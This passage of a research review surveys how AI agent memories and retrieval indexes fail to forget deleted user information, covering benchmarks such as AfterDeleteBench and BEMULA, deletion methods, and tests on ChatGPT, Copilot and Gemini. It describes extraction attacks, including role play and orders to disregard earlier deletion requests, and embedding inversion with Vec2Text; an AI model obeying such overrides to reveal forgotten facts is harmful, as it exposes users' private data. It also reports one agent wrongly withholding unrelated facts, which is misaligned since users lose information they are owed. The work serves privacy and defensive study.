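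$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^{\text{exposed}} - R_i^{\text{never exposed}}\right)$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gap was 0.680 on 200 profiles built from familiar templates and 0.640 on 200 profiles with new templates and vocabulary. The never-exposed twins produced the code in 0 of 200 cases in each set. When the memory held raw messages but no summary, no code was recovered after deletion, so the leak came from the summary.

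This summary is cruder than the ones real agents write. The software joins the text of all the records word for word, so the code certainly survives in it, and the experiment tests whether the model will hand it over. The answer depended heavily on how the profile held the code:

| How the records hold the code | Recovered, familiar templates | Recovered, new templates |
|---|---|---|
| One record states it | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
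| Several records restate it | 38 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Related clues accompany it | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Separate records hold its parts | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The overall figure of about two thirds is therefore an average over three groups with recovery in a large majority of cases and a fourth with none. Asking more questions added little. A fixed script of up to ten questions raised the gap to 0.735 and 0.745, and questioning strategies trained by reinforcement learning did no better. Across all these runs, 3,081 of 3,088 recoveries came on the first question.

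A second experiment shows that splitting a secret does not protect it, despite the zeros in the last row. Each code combined a region, a memorable word and a number, as in the invented code NORTH-HERON-47. Memory contained the three labelled parts but not the complete code, and the rule for joining the parts was public. Saleh and colleagues tested Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-medium on two sets of 104 pairs, and the recovery gaps ranged from 0.615 to 0.990. On the familiar templates, Qwen recovered the code more often from its parts (0.817) than from a complete copy (0.538).

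When the number was missing from memory, no model produced a complete code, but the region and the word each appeared in at least 69 of every 104 replies. A benchmark that counts only exact answers would give these agents a perfect score for forgetting even though they revealed the other two parts of the code.

### Removing the summary and blocking new copies

AfterDeleteBench records which messages went into each summary. When a message is deleted, the software can therefore discard every summary that drew on it and rebuild those summaries from the remaining messages. Recovery then fell to zero in every setting that had leaked before, including the one with separate parts. Saleh and colleagues call this an upper bound because their software knows the source of every summary. They also tested whether the agents could still do ordinary tasks, but every version scored 100 out of 100, so the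 test was too easy to reveal moderate damage.

They also tried a write filter, which keeps a keyed fingerprint of the deleted code and rejects any attempt to save it again. The filter blocked every attempt, but under the ten-question script the agent still revealed the code for 73.5% of the familiar profiles, the same rate as without the filter, because the summary was still in memory.

Blocking the extra copy helped in later sessions with one model, Qwen. Starting from identical memories, Qwen repeated the code in a fresh session in 64 of 76 cases when the filter had blocked the new copy and in all 76 when it hadn't. Mistral and Phi-3 showed no clear effect on the familiar profiles. A filter could guard against backflow once the old copies are gone, but this one compares exact text, so it would miss a variant such as "north heron 47".

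### Disclosures that the scorer missed

In the first version of the benchmark, the prompt instructed models to put the answer in a nested field, but the scoring program looked for it at the top level of the reply. Mistral and Phi-3 followed the instructions and scored zero, which made it look as if they had forgotten everything. Saleh and colleagues hadn't kept those replies, so they repeated the test on new profiles and saved the full text. On the familiar templates, Mistral's replies contained the code in 77 of 104 cases and Phi-3's in 78, but the program scored all of these as failures. Once the instructions matched the scoring program, the recovery gap was 0.721 for Mistral and 0.750 for Phi-3.

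The mismatch could also reverse an effect. Under the old format, letting Qwen save the code again seemed to lower its later recall from 72 to 55 of 76 cases, although the code appeared somewhere in all 76 replies either way. Khan and colleagues found that faulty scoring could give multimodal models credit for wrong answers. The error here is more dangerous because it made leaking agents look safe.

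### Tracing what a message influenced

AfterDeleteBench has a single layer of summaries, but in a long conversation, a reply can draw on earlier replies that themselves drew on earlier ones. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps a graph of these dependencies so that it can delete the whole chain.

Let $\mathrm{context}(m)$ be the set of messages in the prompt when the model wrote reply $m$, and let $\mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)$ be the set of replies whose prompts included $m$. The *dependence set* of a message contains the message, every reply that had it in the prompt, every reply that had one of those in the prompt, and so on:

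$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \in \mathrm{context}^{-1}(m)} \mathrm{Dep}(m')$$

Correct deletion of $m$ removes everything in $\mathrm{Dep}(m)$ from the history and keeps everything else. Ohrimenko illustrates this with a conversation of eight messages that begins with the user saying "I live in Paris":

| Message | Writer | Earlier messages in the prompt | After deleting message 1 |
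|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | – | Removed |
| 2 | Model | 1 | Removed |
| 3 | User | – | Kept |
| 4 | Model | 1, 3 | Removed |
| 5 | User | – | Kept |
| 6 | Model | 5 | Kept |
| 7 | User | – | Kept |
| 8 | Model | 1, 7 | Removed |

A search for the statement about Paris would find messages 1 and 2 but miss replies 4 and 8, from which a reader can still work out where the user lives. In the graph, arrows lead from message 1 to 2, 4 and 8, and no further arrows leave those three, so $\mathrm{Dep}(1) = \{1, 2, 4, 8\}$. Reply 6 stays because its prompt held only message 5.

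This selective result depends on what goes into each prompt. Chatbots usually include the most recent exchange, which makes deletion remove far more of the conversation. Suppose every prompt contains the new message and the exchange before it. Reply 4 then has messages 1 and 2 in its prompt, reply 6 has 3 and 4, and reply 8 has 5 and 6. Deleting message 1 removes reply 2, which removes reply 4, and so on to the end of the conversation, even if the topic changed long ago. Ohrimenko concludes that every later message must be deleted. The formal definition doesn't require deleting the user's own messages, but a memory of questions without answers would be of limited use.

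Information from an old message can remain in the prompt after the message itself drops out. In another of Ohrimenko's examples, the prompt included only the last five messages. By reply 8, it no longer included message 1, but it still included reply 4, which contained the location.

DeLLM therefore builds each prompt from a few relevant messages:

1. When a message arrives, DeLLM retrieves up to five stored messages with the most similar embeddings, ignoring any with a cosine similarity of 0.25 or less.
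2. The model writes its reply from those messages and the new one.
3. DeLLM stores the new message and the reply, and adds an arrow to the reply from everything in its prompt.
4. When the user asks for a deletion, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows all the arrows that lead from them, and removes every message it reaches.

It doesn't store the deletion request, since "Forget that I live in Paris" would put the city back into memory.

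### How well DeLLM deletes

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on two sets of facts that a user tells the agent. The first has 40 facts to forget, about two of TOFU's fictitious authors, and 400 facts to keep, about 20 others. The second has ten short statements about each of 100 invented people, and the user later deletes one statement per person. The table gives accuracy on the facts to forget, before and after the deletion requests, as judged by a language model.

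| Model and memory | Author facts | Personal facts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano, no memory | 32.5% | 1% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, full history | 75% → 70% | 100% → 96% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, DeLLM | 95% → 27.5% | 100% → 2.5% |
| gpt-5-nano, no memory | 35% | 1.7% |
| gpt-5-nano, full history | 89% → 95% | 100% → 98.5% |
| gpt-5-nano, DeLLM | 92.5% → 37.5% | 100% → 2.5% |

The model without memory stands in for one that never saw the deleted record, and DeLLM came close to it every time. DeLLM scored at most 2.5 points higher, or one question in 40, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 1.5. Ohrimenko checked the stored messages and found no trace of the answers, so the remaining correct replies were guesses. The full-history agent is a weak baseline because its only means of deletion was an instruction to remove things when asked. In Ohrimenko's examples, ChatGPT and Copilot also repeated facts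 after being asked to remove them.

Accuracy on the retained facts didn't fall. For the authors, it rose from 83.5% to 89.3% with gpt-4.1-nano and from 76.3% to 85.3% with gpt-5-nano, perhaps because the deleted facts no longer took up places in the prompt. But this is a lenient test of the damage, because the user stated all the retained facts directly, and the arrows in the graph lead only to the model's replies, so following them can't delete a retained fact. An agent could lose a travel plan it had spent an hour working out, and none of the experiment's questions would detect the loss.

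Short prompts reduce accuracy even when nobody deletes anything. On a set of long conversations between people, DeLLM with gpt-4.1-nano answered 79% of questions correctly, compared with 84% for the full history. With gpt-5-nano, the figures were 69% and 76%.

As an alternative, Ohrimenko tried deleting every message that resembled the request, testing several similarity thresholds on 20 of the invented people. At a threshold of 0.2, accuracy on the deleted facts fell to 9%, and accuracy on the retained facts fell from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM on the deleted facts required a threshold of 0.1, which cut accuracy on the retained facts to 25.8%. A threshold is also hard to choose in advance, because a value of 0.4 left about half the deleted facts recoverable for these people but only 18% in the long conversations.

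DeLLM misses clues to deleted information when the user wrote those clues. If someone deletes "I live in Paris" but has also typed "I usually run next to the river Seine", DeLLM doesn't link the two messages, because the model wrote neither of them.

### Withdrawing records and publishing replacements

Deleting a whole summary because of one sentence wastes the rest of it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) aims to save what is still usable. The method first withdraws every record derived from the deleted one, so that the agent can't use any of them during the repair. It then builds replacements from the surviving sources, tests them, and returns a replacement to service only if it passes and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

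Some repairs cost more than they are worth. With $w_i$ for the value of repairing record $i$, $c_i$ for the cost, and $x_i$ equal to 1 if the system repairs it and 0 otherwise, the method chooses the repairs that maximise

$$\sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\,x_i \qquad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.3$, so a repair's net score is its value minus 0.3 times its cost. Suppose that repairing a daily summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 4, for a net score of $-0.2$, and repairing a profile that depends on the summary has a value of 3 and a cost of 2, for a net score of 2.4. The summary isn't worth repairing alone, but the pair scores 2.2, so the system repairs both. A standard graph algorithm finds the best combination of repairs exactly.

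Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems on records of agents using tools and working across sessions. After a deletion, the existing systems left between 69.8% and 89.6% of the affected records available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, but this follows from its design, because its first step withdraws everything that the provenance graph connects to the deleted record.

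After deletions, the method returned valid replacements for only 22.4% of the potentially repairable records in the tool-use data and 5.1% in the multi-session data. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these rates to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many derived records needed the deleted source as an input, so nothing could replace them. When the source was corrected instead of deleted, the rates were 45.1% and 33.1%.

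The zero leakage also depends on a complete graph. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of its links at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed in use; with 5% dropped, 61.8% did. One missing link can hide a record and everything later derived from it. Withdrawing records also doesn't change a model's weights, so a skill trained into them remains. Methods such as Synchronized Backflow Unlearning therefore treat weights and memory together.

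### Keeping a fact that has another source

Biringa, Yannul and colleagues (2026), in *Stashbird*, store memory as a graph in which people and things are nodes and facts about them are relations. Each relation $r$ has a support set $P(r)$ of the conversation episodes that back it up. When the user deletes episode $d$, the system updates the set:

$$P(r) \leftarrow P(r) \setminus \{d\}$$

If the relation has no sources left, the system removes it from the graph and the search index. Otherwise it stays, with one source fewer. A person or thing that has no sources left but still has neighbours remains as a node to keep the graph connected, without the details that came from the deleted episode. The system also removes summaries of groups of connected nodes from the search index until it rewrites them.

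Biringa and colleagues ran 263 deletions on two sets of conversations. Stashbird removed every relation that had lost its last source and kept the rest. Deleting only the episode left all the unsupported relations in place. Deleting everything the episode touched removed 481 relations that still had support, counting repeats across the tests. Annotations supplied the facts and their sources, so the results show that the bookkeeping works but don't test whether a model can identify the sources correctly.

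The procedure leaves the overall conversation summary and the saved working context unchanged. Stashbird uses both when it extracts facts from later messages, so a deleted fact could return to the graph as a new relation with a new source.

Whether a system should keep a fact that has another source depends on the request. Suppose the neighbour mentioned Skerrow in two conversations and deletes the first. Stashbird keeps the relation between Ruth Pellow and Skerrow, and MemoRepair could write the town back into the profile from the second conversation. DeLLM also keeps the second mention unless its search matches it to the request. These results are correct if the neighbour wanted to remove only one conversation, but a request to remove Ruth Pellow's home town has to cover every message that mentions it.

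### Running the session again

A fact can still have some influence on an agent even when no record states it. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, studied agents in the middle of a session, when a secret may remain in summaries, plans, and the model's stored calculations for text it has already read. Deleting the saved memory record did not change leakage, which stayed at 86%, 97% and 100% on three sets of tasks.

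In another test, the user withdrew a preference against one provider, and the agent then chose between that provider and a nearly equivalent one. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time. After the memory record was deleted, the agent avoided the provider every time without mentioning the reason. Also removing the source message, but keeping the records derived from it, only reduced this to 80%. Both agents would have passed a test that searches their replies for the deleted information.

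Yao and colleagues repair this by returning the agent to its state just before the information arrived and replaying everything since, with the information left out. If it arrived at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, the replay takes $T-\tau+1$ steps. An agent that has to forget something from step 90 of 100 reruns 11 steps instead of 100. After replay, the agent avoided the provider 32% of the time, the same rate as a reference agent that never saw the information. Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, against 1,235 for a complete restart, though part of that saving relied on labels marking which later turns were unrelated to the information.

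The match is exact only if the same inputs would have arrived anyway. Replay can't undo an email the agent has already sent. It also reuses the user's later messages, though the user might have worded some of them differently after a different reply.

### Too much provenance or too little

All these repairs depend on deciding which earlier texts count as sources of a new record. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules. The strict rule counts everything that was in the prompt when the model wrote the record. The looser rule counts only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the new record's.

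The strict rule can be very destructive. If users delete a random share $p$ of the turns in a conversation, a record written from $f$ turns survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

For $p = 0.01$, a record based on four turns has a 3.9% chance of being lost, and one based on 130 turns has a 73% chance. Ameur and colleagues measured similar losses when they deleted 1% of turns. This erased 3.8% of the records when the model wrote from windows of four turns, and 73.0% when it wrote session summaries and also read earlier ones. Most of those records may never have used the deleted turn. If the neighbour's daily summary also mentions a dentist's appointment, deleting the summary to remove Ruth Pellow's address removes the appointment too.

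Smaller windows reduce this loss, and the agents in these experiments also answered questions better with them. The software can also rewrite lost records from the surviving turns, which takes one model call for each affected session or window. The looser rule deletes less, but it can miss a source. For example, a summary that resembles three messages about gardening may also contain a clause from a fourth message about where Ruth Pellow lives.

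Even the strict rule misses facts that someone can infer from separate records. Suppose the neighbour's calendar lists lunch at Ruth Pellow's house on Thursday, and a receipt shows a train ticket to Skerrow for the same day. Neither record came from the deleted message, so provenance gives no reason to remove them, but together they suggest where she lives.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested this problem with 456 secrets hidden in long conversations. Each secret has messages that state it and about eight others that imply it when combined. With $D$ for the messages that state the secret, and $S$ for any smallest group of messages that implies it, a set of deletions $X$ succeeds if

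$$D \subseteq X \quad\text{and}\quad X \cap S \neq \varnothing \text{ for every } S$$

The deletion has to remove every direct statement and break every group. In the example, deleting either the lunch or the train ticket would be enough. A secret in the benchmark has almost 16 such groups on average.

Zhang and colleagues first deleted only the direct statements of the secrets and everything derived from them, across five memory designs and four models. When they gave the model the surviving evidence, it still worked out between 85% and 99% of the secrets. Tracing derivations therefore can't identify all the records from which a model could infer a secret. The researchers had designed the evidence to be sufficient, however, so these figures don't measure how often real conversations contain such evidence. Agents found less of the evidence when they searched for it themselves. In the design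 that stores and retrieves single messages, they answered 57% to 60% of the questions after the deletion, down from 91% to 95% before it.

After a record was deleted, making its secret unrecoverable took three further deletions on average and never more than five. Zhang and colleagues allowed ten, and had a model choose them from the 20 messages that the memory's search returned for the request. Between 39% and 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. Some of the messages that revealed a secret didn't resemble the request, so choosing the same number of deletions from a wider pool helped more than deleting all 20 of the original candidates.

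## Whether memory systems obey a user's request to forget

In most experiments on deleted records, the researchers told the software which record to remove. A user is more likely to type "Please forget my address". The agent then has to recognise this as an instruction about its memory, find every stored item the request covers, and remove those items without changing anything else. Any of these steps can fail even if the agent replies that it has forgotten.

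### Six kinds of request

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, test all four steps together. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 invented users, each with a series of conversations that runs from about 100 turns to 3,500. The researchers inserted 135 requests to forget:

| What the user wants forgotten | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A physical examination in December 2024 |
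| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a cycling route |
| A category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived in their home, which no message states |
| A period | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
| A fact that has changed | 21 | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now Italian |

These requests range from blunt commands to messages that are hard to recognise because they avoid words such as "delete" and only describe the result the user wants. Other requests are hard to carry out because the matching items don't resemble the request. For example, a request to forget "my financial information" has to cover a note about an account that the user pays into through work. When the user asks the system to forget an inference, BEMULA accepts either deleting the facts behind it or keeping them and no longer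 drawing the inference.

### Why each conversation needs a control version

A system that says it doesn't know an address may have deleted it or never stored it. Xie and colleagues therefore pair each conversation with a control that is identical except that small talk replaces the request to forget and the assistant's confirmation. The control agent in BEMULA receives the secret, unlike the one in AfterDeleteBench, so its answers show what the system would have remembered without the request.

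The system reads one version, then answers each question in a fresh session, so the answer has to come from memory. The 1,742 questions form five suites:

- Retention questions ask for the fact in the control version.
- Efficacy questions ask for it in the same words after the request. The system should reply that the information is unavailable or, if the fact has changed, give the new value.
- Preservation questions cover three facts per user that no request mentions.
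- Relearning questions come after the user states a new fact of the same kind, to catch systems that have blocked a whole topic.
- Attack questions try to extract the forgotten fact with an indirect question, role play, an order to disregard earlier deletion requests, a yes-or-no guess, or clues from related facts.

The score for a suite $S$ is

$$M(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} z_i c_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if the system handles question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. For efficacy and preservation questions, $c_i$ is 1 only if the system knew the answer in the control version. For an attack, it is 1 only if the same attack extracted the fact there. Questions about new values have no such condition. A system that never stored an address gets $z_i = 1$ for not revealing it but $c_i = 0$, and so earns nothing. A language model grades the answers, and its verdicts matched a person's on 98 of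 100 sampled items.

### Almost no request passes in full

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, plus a Full Context agent that has no separate memory and keeps the whole transcript in its prompt. Each ran on up to three language models. These are the percentages for all seven on GPT-5.6-Luna and for three of them on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| System | Retention | Efficacy | Preservation | Relearning | Attack | Overall score |
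|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-5.6-Luna* | | | | | | |
| Full Context | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 98.2 | 27.6 | 23.1 |
| Naive RAG | 75.9 | 14.7 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 78.9 | 25.6 | 12.4 |
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 77.2 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 88.6 | 24.7 | 20.7 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 | 15.1 |
| SimpleMem | 93.3 | 16.1 | 82.7 | 90.4 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
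| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | | | | | | |
| Full Context | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| LangMem | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 89.5 | 35.7 | 31.0 |
| Mem0 | 87.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 12.6 | 11.5 |

A request passes in full only if the system correctly answers every question about it and that user's three preservation questions. LangMem on DeepSeek did best, passing two of 135 requests (1.5%), and most systems passed none. The standard is strict because each request involves about 15 questions on average. A system with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would pass only about a fifth of the requests. But no system came near 90% on efficacy or attack questions, so the strict standard explains little of the failure.

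Xie and colleagues infer from LangMem's attack score of 35.7% that it still leaks the fact in roughly two thirds of attacks. The true leak rate could be lower, because an attack that fails in both versions also earns no credit.

### What each system can do with the request

Several of the systems cannot delete memories during a conversation. Naive RAG saves every turn as text and retrieves the five most relevant turns for each question. A request to forget is just saved as another turn. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a request can affect only the notes for its own stretch. LightMem revises its memory offline, which is too late for a request made in the conversation.

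Mem0 compares each new turn with similar stored facts, and the language model decides whether to add, update or delete an entry. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the model evidently seldom deleted the right entry. Mem0 earned credit for forgetting on 8.5% of questions and for resisting 4.7% of extraction attempts. For requests about a single fact, its efficacy was zero. Its failed answers usually repeated word for word the value the user had asked it to forget.

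A-MEM can't delete a note, but it can rewrite related notes when a new one arrives, so a request to forget a fact may overwrite it. On GPT-5.6-Luna, A-MEM's efficacy was 46.2% for single facts and 52.0% for combinations of facts, the highest of the memory systems.

LangMem is the only system with a dedicated removal step that runs during the conversation. The step is off by default, so Xie and colleagues turned it on. It can remove only the notes that the software retrieves for the current batch of messages, so any note the search misses stays in memory. This may be why LangMem did worse in long conversations. On GPT-5.6-Luna, its efficacy was 66.7% in the ten shortest conversations and 21.9% in the ten longest.

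The Full Context agent deletes nothing, so its model can only treat a request to forget as an instruction, which another instruction can override. On GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent was scored as resisting only 9.7% of the attacks that told it to disregard earlier deletion requests.

An ordinary indirect question drew out the fact more often than that override did in most systems that still stored it. Naive RAG on GPT-5.6-Luna resisted 26.2% of the overrides but only 6.3% of the indirect questions. One possible reason is that the override mentions deletion, so the search also retrieves the user's saved request to forget, and the model then obeys it.

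### Forgetting too much

On GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem answered only 20% of the preservation questions correctly in both versions. It had deleted facts that no request covered, such as a user's street address. The overall score penalises this by multiplying a measure of forgetting by a measure of usefulness:

$$\text{Score} = \sqrt{\text{efficacy}\times\text{attack}}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{preservation}\times\text{relearning}}$$

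For LangMem on GPT-5.6-Luna, this gives

$$\sqrt{0.379\times0.256}\times\sqrt{0.200\times0.789} = 0.311\times0.397 = 0.124$$

or 12.4%. On DeepSeek, the forgetting factor is only a little higher, at 0.381, but the usefulness factor doubles to 0.814, and the score rises to 31.0%. An invented system that wiped its whole memory at every request could score 100% on efficacy, attacks and relearning. Its preservation would be zero, so its score would be

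$$\sqrt{1\times1}\times\sqrt{0\times1} = 0$$

A system that ignored every request would also score zero, because its efficacy would be zero.

LangMem's 20% preservation score is partly due to poor storage as well as careless deletion. Its retention on GPT-5.6-Luna was only 50.4% without a request to forget, and a preservation question earns credit only if the system also answers it in the control version. If LangMem stored the unrelated facts equally badly, poor storage would account for about 50 of the 80 missing points and the requests to forget for about 30. On DeepSeek, LangMem was the most balanced memory system, but its 2.5-point lead over Full Context is within sampling error.

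Full Context on DeepSeek had a different problem, because the request to forget one thing made the model withhold others. The model still had the entire transcript, but it failed 81 of the 150 preservation questions, and in 66 of those cases it replied that it didn't have the information.

Ohrimenko suggests that the software list the messages it would delete, with the reason for each, and ask the user to confirm. The user could then stop the street address from being deleted. The list would help less with items the search had missed, since they wouldn't be on it.

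### Replacing a fact without erasing it

Requests to replace a fact seem to work. On the two stronger models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. This only requires storing the new value and preferring it to the old one, which memory systems already do. The old value often stays in memory, and no system was scored as resisting more than 30.5% of attacks. Keeping the old value may be acceptable when a user changes a restaurant preference, but not when a user gives a new address and wants the old one erased.

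Categories and periods were the hardest to forget because the system had to find many separate entries. Only Full Context and LangMem ever exceeded 30% efficacy on them.

BEMULA's conversations are synthetic and come from one generation process, so real requests may be easier or harder to interpret. The test also never calls a system's own delete function. These systems rarely act correctly when a user asks them in conversation to forget something, but a developer who deleted the entries directly could do better.

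### What ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini did

In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried to make three commercial assistants forget information. After the user asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to forget a fact, it brought up that fact in the next exchange. The user also removed a sensitive detail from Microsoft 365 Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it wouldn't retain the detail but later referred to it, because the detail was still in the chat history.

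Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, so Ohrimenko tested whether deleting them was enough to make it forget what they revealed. A user told Gemini 3.6 Flash that they lived in Paris, asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums, and then deleted every exchange that named the city. The remaining replies mentioned the Seine and the Louvre. When the user asked for a paragraph for a job application, Gemini gave Paris as the preferred city.

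These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen. Ohrimenko reported them to the companies, which acknowledged the reports.

### What the companies say they delete

The failures are consistent with the companies' documentation, which describes saved memories and chats as separate records. The table is based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, help pages from Microsoft and Google, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

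| The user's action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | The memory, though OpenAI may keep logs of it for up to 30 days | Mentions in past chats |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | The chat, from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Saved memories made from it; data that OpenAI has de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons |
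| ChatGPT: choose "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | The original source |
| Copilot: delete a saved memory | The memory | Chats, and details that Copilot inferred from them |
| Copilot: delete every chat that mentions a fact | The chats and, within seven days, traces of the fact in the inferred details | Saved memories |
| Copilot: turn off chat history | Details inferred from all earlier chats, after 30 days | Saved memories |
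| Gemini: delete a chat | The chat | Copies that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years and unlinked from the account; public links to the chat |

Microsoft says users can ask Copilot in a chat not to use something for personalisation. To remove it completely, Microsoft tells them to delete the saved memory and then turn off chat history. Turning off chat history also discards everything Copilot has inferred from earlier chats, even if the user wanted to lose only a little of it. If the user turns chat history back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the deleted memories.

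ChatGPT can also relearn a fact from an old chat. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a new version of a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many past conversations. A user who turns memory off and later back on may find that ChatGPT has created new memories from chats still in their history. This is backflow within a single product, and the user has to delete the sources to prevent it.

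Suppose the neighbour wants ChatGPT to forget that Ruth Pellow lives in Skerrow. Under OpenAI's instructions, the neighbour must remove the town from the memory summary and saved memories, delete every regular or archived chat and every library file that mentions it, and disconnect any app that contains it. Because ChatGPT offers no way to delete a single prompt, as Ohrimenko points out, the neighbour also loses everything else in those chats. Disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't delete past chats that used its content.

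Microsoft doesn't apply a company's usual deletion rules to Copilot's memory, so if the company has set Copilot chats to expire after three months, the memories made from them don't expire. Google warns that after a Gemini user deletes an email or photo from a connected app, Gemini's behaviour may take days to change.

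## Forgetting when facts come from retrieved documents

Deleting a document from an index should be simpler than deleting a remark from a conversation. The model didn't write the village newsletter that gives Ruth Pellow's address, and the operator knows which file to delete.

Most systems that answer from documents use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software searches an index for the passages closest to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from these passages and from what it learned in training.

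When a model retrieves a fact from a document, deleting the document can remove the fact without retraining the model or damaging its other knowledge. This works only if the index also drops the passage, no summary or other document repeats the fact, and the model never learned it in training.

The operator also has to delete the newsletter file from the folder. If they remove only its passages, the next scheduled indexing run could bring the address back. Removing only the passages is much like *de-indexing* a web page, which hides the page from search results but leaves it on its website. Vilella and Ruffo (2025) explain in *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* that search engines usually honour a "right to be forgotten" request this way.

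### Deleted passages that stay on disk

Many vector databases link each embedding to its near neighbours and search by following these links. Removing an embedding would break some of the paths, so the software often marks it as deleted and leaves it out of search results. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia records into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500. The database no longer returned those records, but all 500 embeddings were still in its files, practically unchanged. One common index type in FAISS, a vector search library, has no delete function.

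A program called Vec2Text can partly reconstruct text from its embedding. It recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. Some of these might have been guesses, so the researchers also examined 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data. Vec2Text recovered identifying information from nine of them. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it on similar text. The attack also requires access to the database files.

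Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting a user's deleted embeddings and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings and cut recovery to zero. But the scrambled embeddings stayed in the index, and searches then found only 90.4% of the correct neighbours. The researchers point out that rebuilding an index doesn't help against someone who copied the old files. Destroying the key doesn't help either if the copy was made before the encryption.

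### Search results after a deletion

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, asked whether a deleted record can still influence an application that never shows it again. Inserting the record had changed the links between its neighbours, so later searches might follow different paths than if the index had never held it.

They first confirmed that deletion works in the ordinary sense. In 270 trials across five databases, no deleted record appeared among the top 40 results. They then took 500 invented personal records in ChromaDB and chose 18 to delete, repeating each deletion with three random seeds. For a query that ranked the chosen record first, they averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after the deletion and measured the distance between the averages:

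$$\Delta = \|\mu_{\text{before}} - \mu_{\text{after}}\|$$

When Mukkuzhi and colleagues deleted the target record, the median distance was 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. Deleting the target caused the larger shift in 53 of 54 comparisons and also changed the wording of the retrieved text more. They conclude that the deleted record continues to influence retrieval.

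The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because a perfect index would also show a shift. When the top record $x$ disappears, the sixth-ranked record $n$ moves into the top five, and the average changes by $(x-n)/5$. Since all the embeddings have length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.71 between $x$ and $n$ would produce a distance of 0.1522. That similarity would be unremarkable for two records on similar subjects. The control deletion removes nothing from the top five, so it should cause a smaller shift.

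Results after deletion should be compared with those from an index that never contained the record. Mukkuzhi and colleagues define successful erasure this way, but say they can't observe such an index in a deployed system. They came close to building one when they reconstructed their local index from the surviving records. The distance was again 0.1522, which they count as a failure of the rebuild. It looks more like evidence that ordinary deletion had already produced the same results as an index that never contained the record. They also propose repairing the links, which reduces the distance to 0.0012. By their own formula, that would mean the top five results barely changed when the first of them disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with a successful deletion.

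Deletion does cause a smaller leak, because someone who can query the application before and after it can sometimes tell that a record was removed. With five queries, the researchers detected this 61.1% of the time. But that person could have read the record before it was deleted.

### Summaries that mix documents

Some RAG systems also build a graph by having a language model extract people, places and the relations between them from each passage. A search can then connect facts from different documents. If one document places Ruth Pellow's piano lessons in the chapel hall and another places the hall in the town of Skerrow, the graph links her to the town.

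Deletion is harder here because the model often writes new text from several sources. LightRAG merges the descriptions of a person into one. Microsoft's GraphRAG groups related entities into communities and has the model write a report on each. If a description of Ruth Pellow draws on the newsletter, a concert programme and a parish list, no software can remove what came from the newsletter from the finished paragraph, so the model has to rewrite it from the other two. Until then, the text can describe an outdated version of the graph. *post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that deletes all its community reports before writing new ones and warns users when a report is older than the latest change to the graph.

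*LIGHTFOOT* (Allu, 2026) reviewed the code of 17 open-source graph systems. Five can delete a document along with what they derived from it, but none has documentation or tests that address whether the result matches a graph that never contained the document.

Lightfoot, Allu's own system, avoids text that combines sources. A language model reads each passage once, on its own, and extracts up to 12 entities and 12 facts. The software stores these with their source passage and builds everything else by fixed rules. It links two names of the same type if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, and treats each connected group of names as one entity. It also adds a weaker "synonym" link between any two entities whose names have a similarity of at least 0.80.

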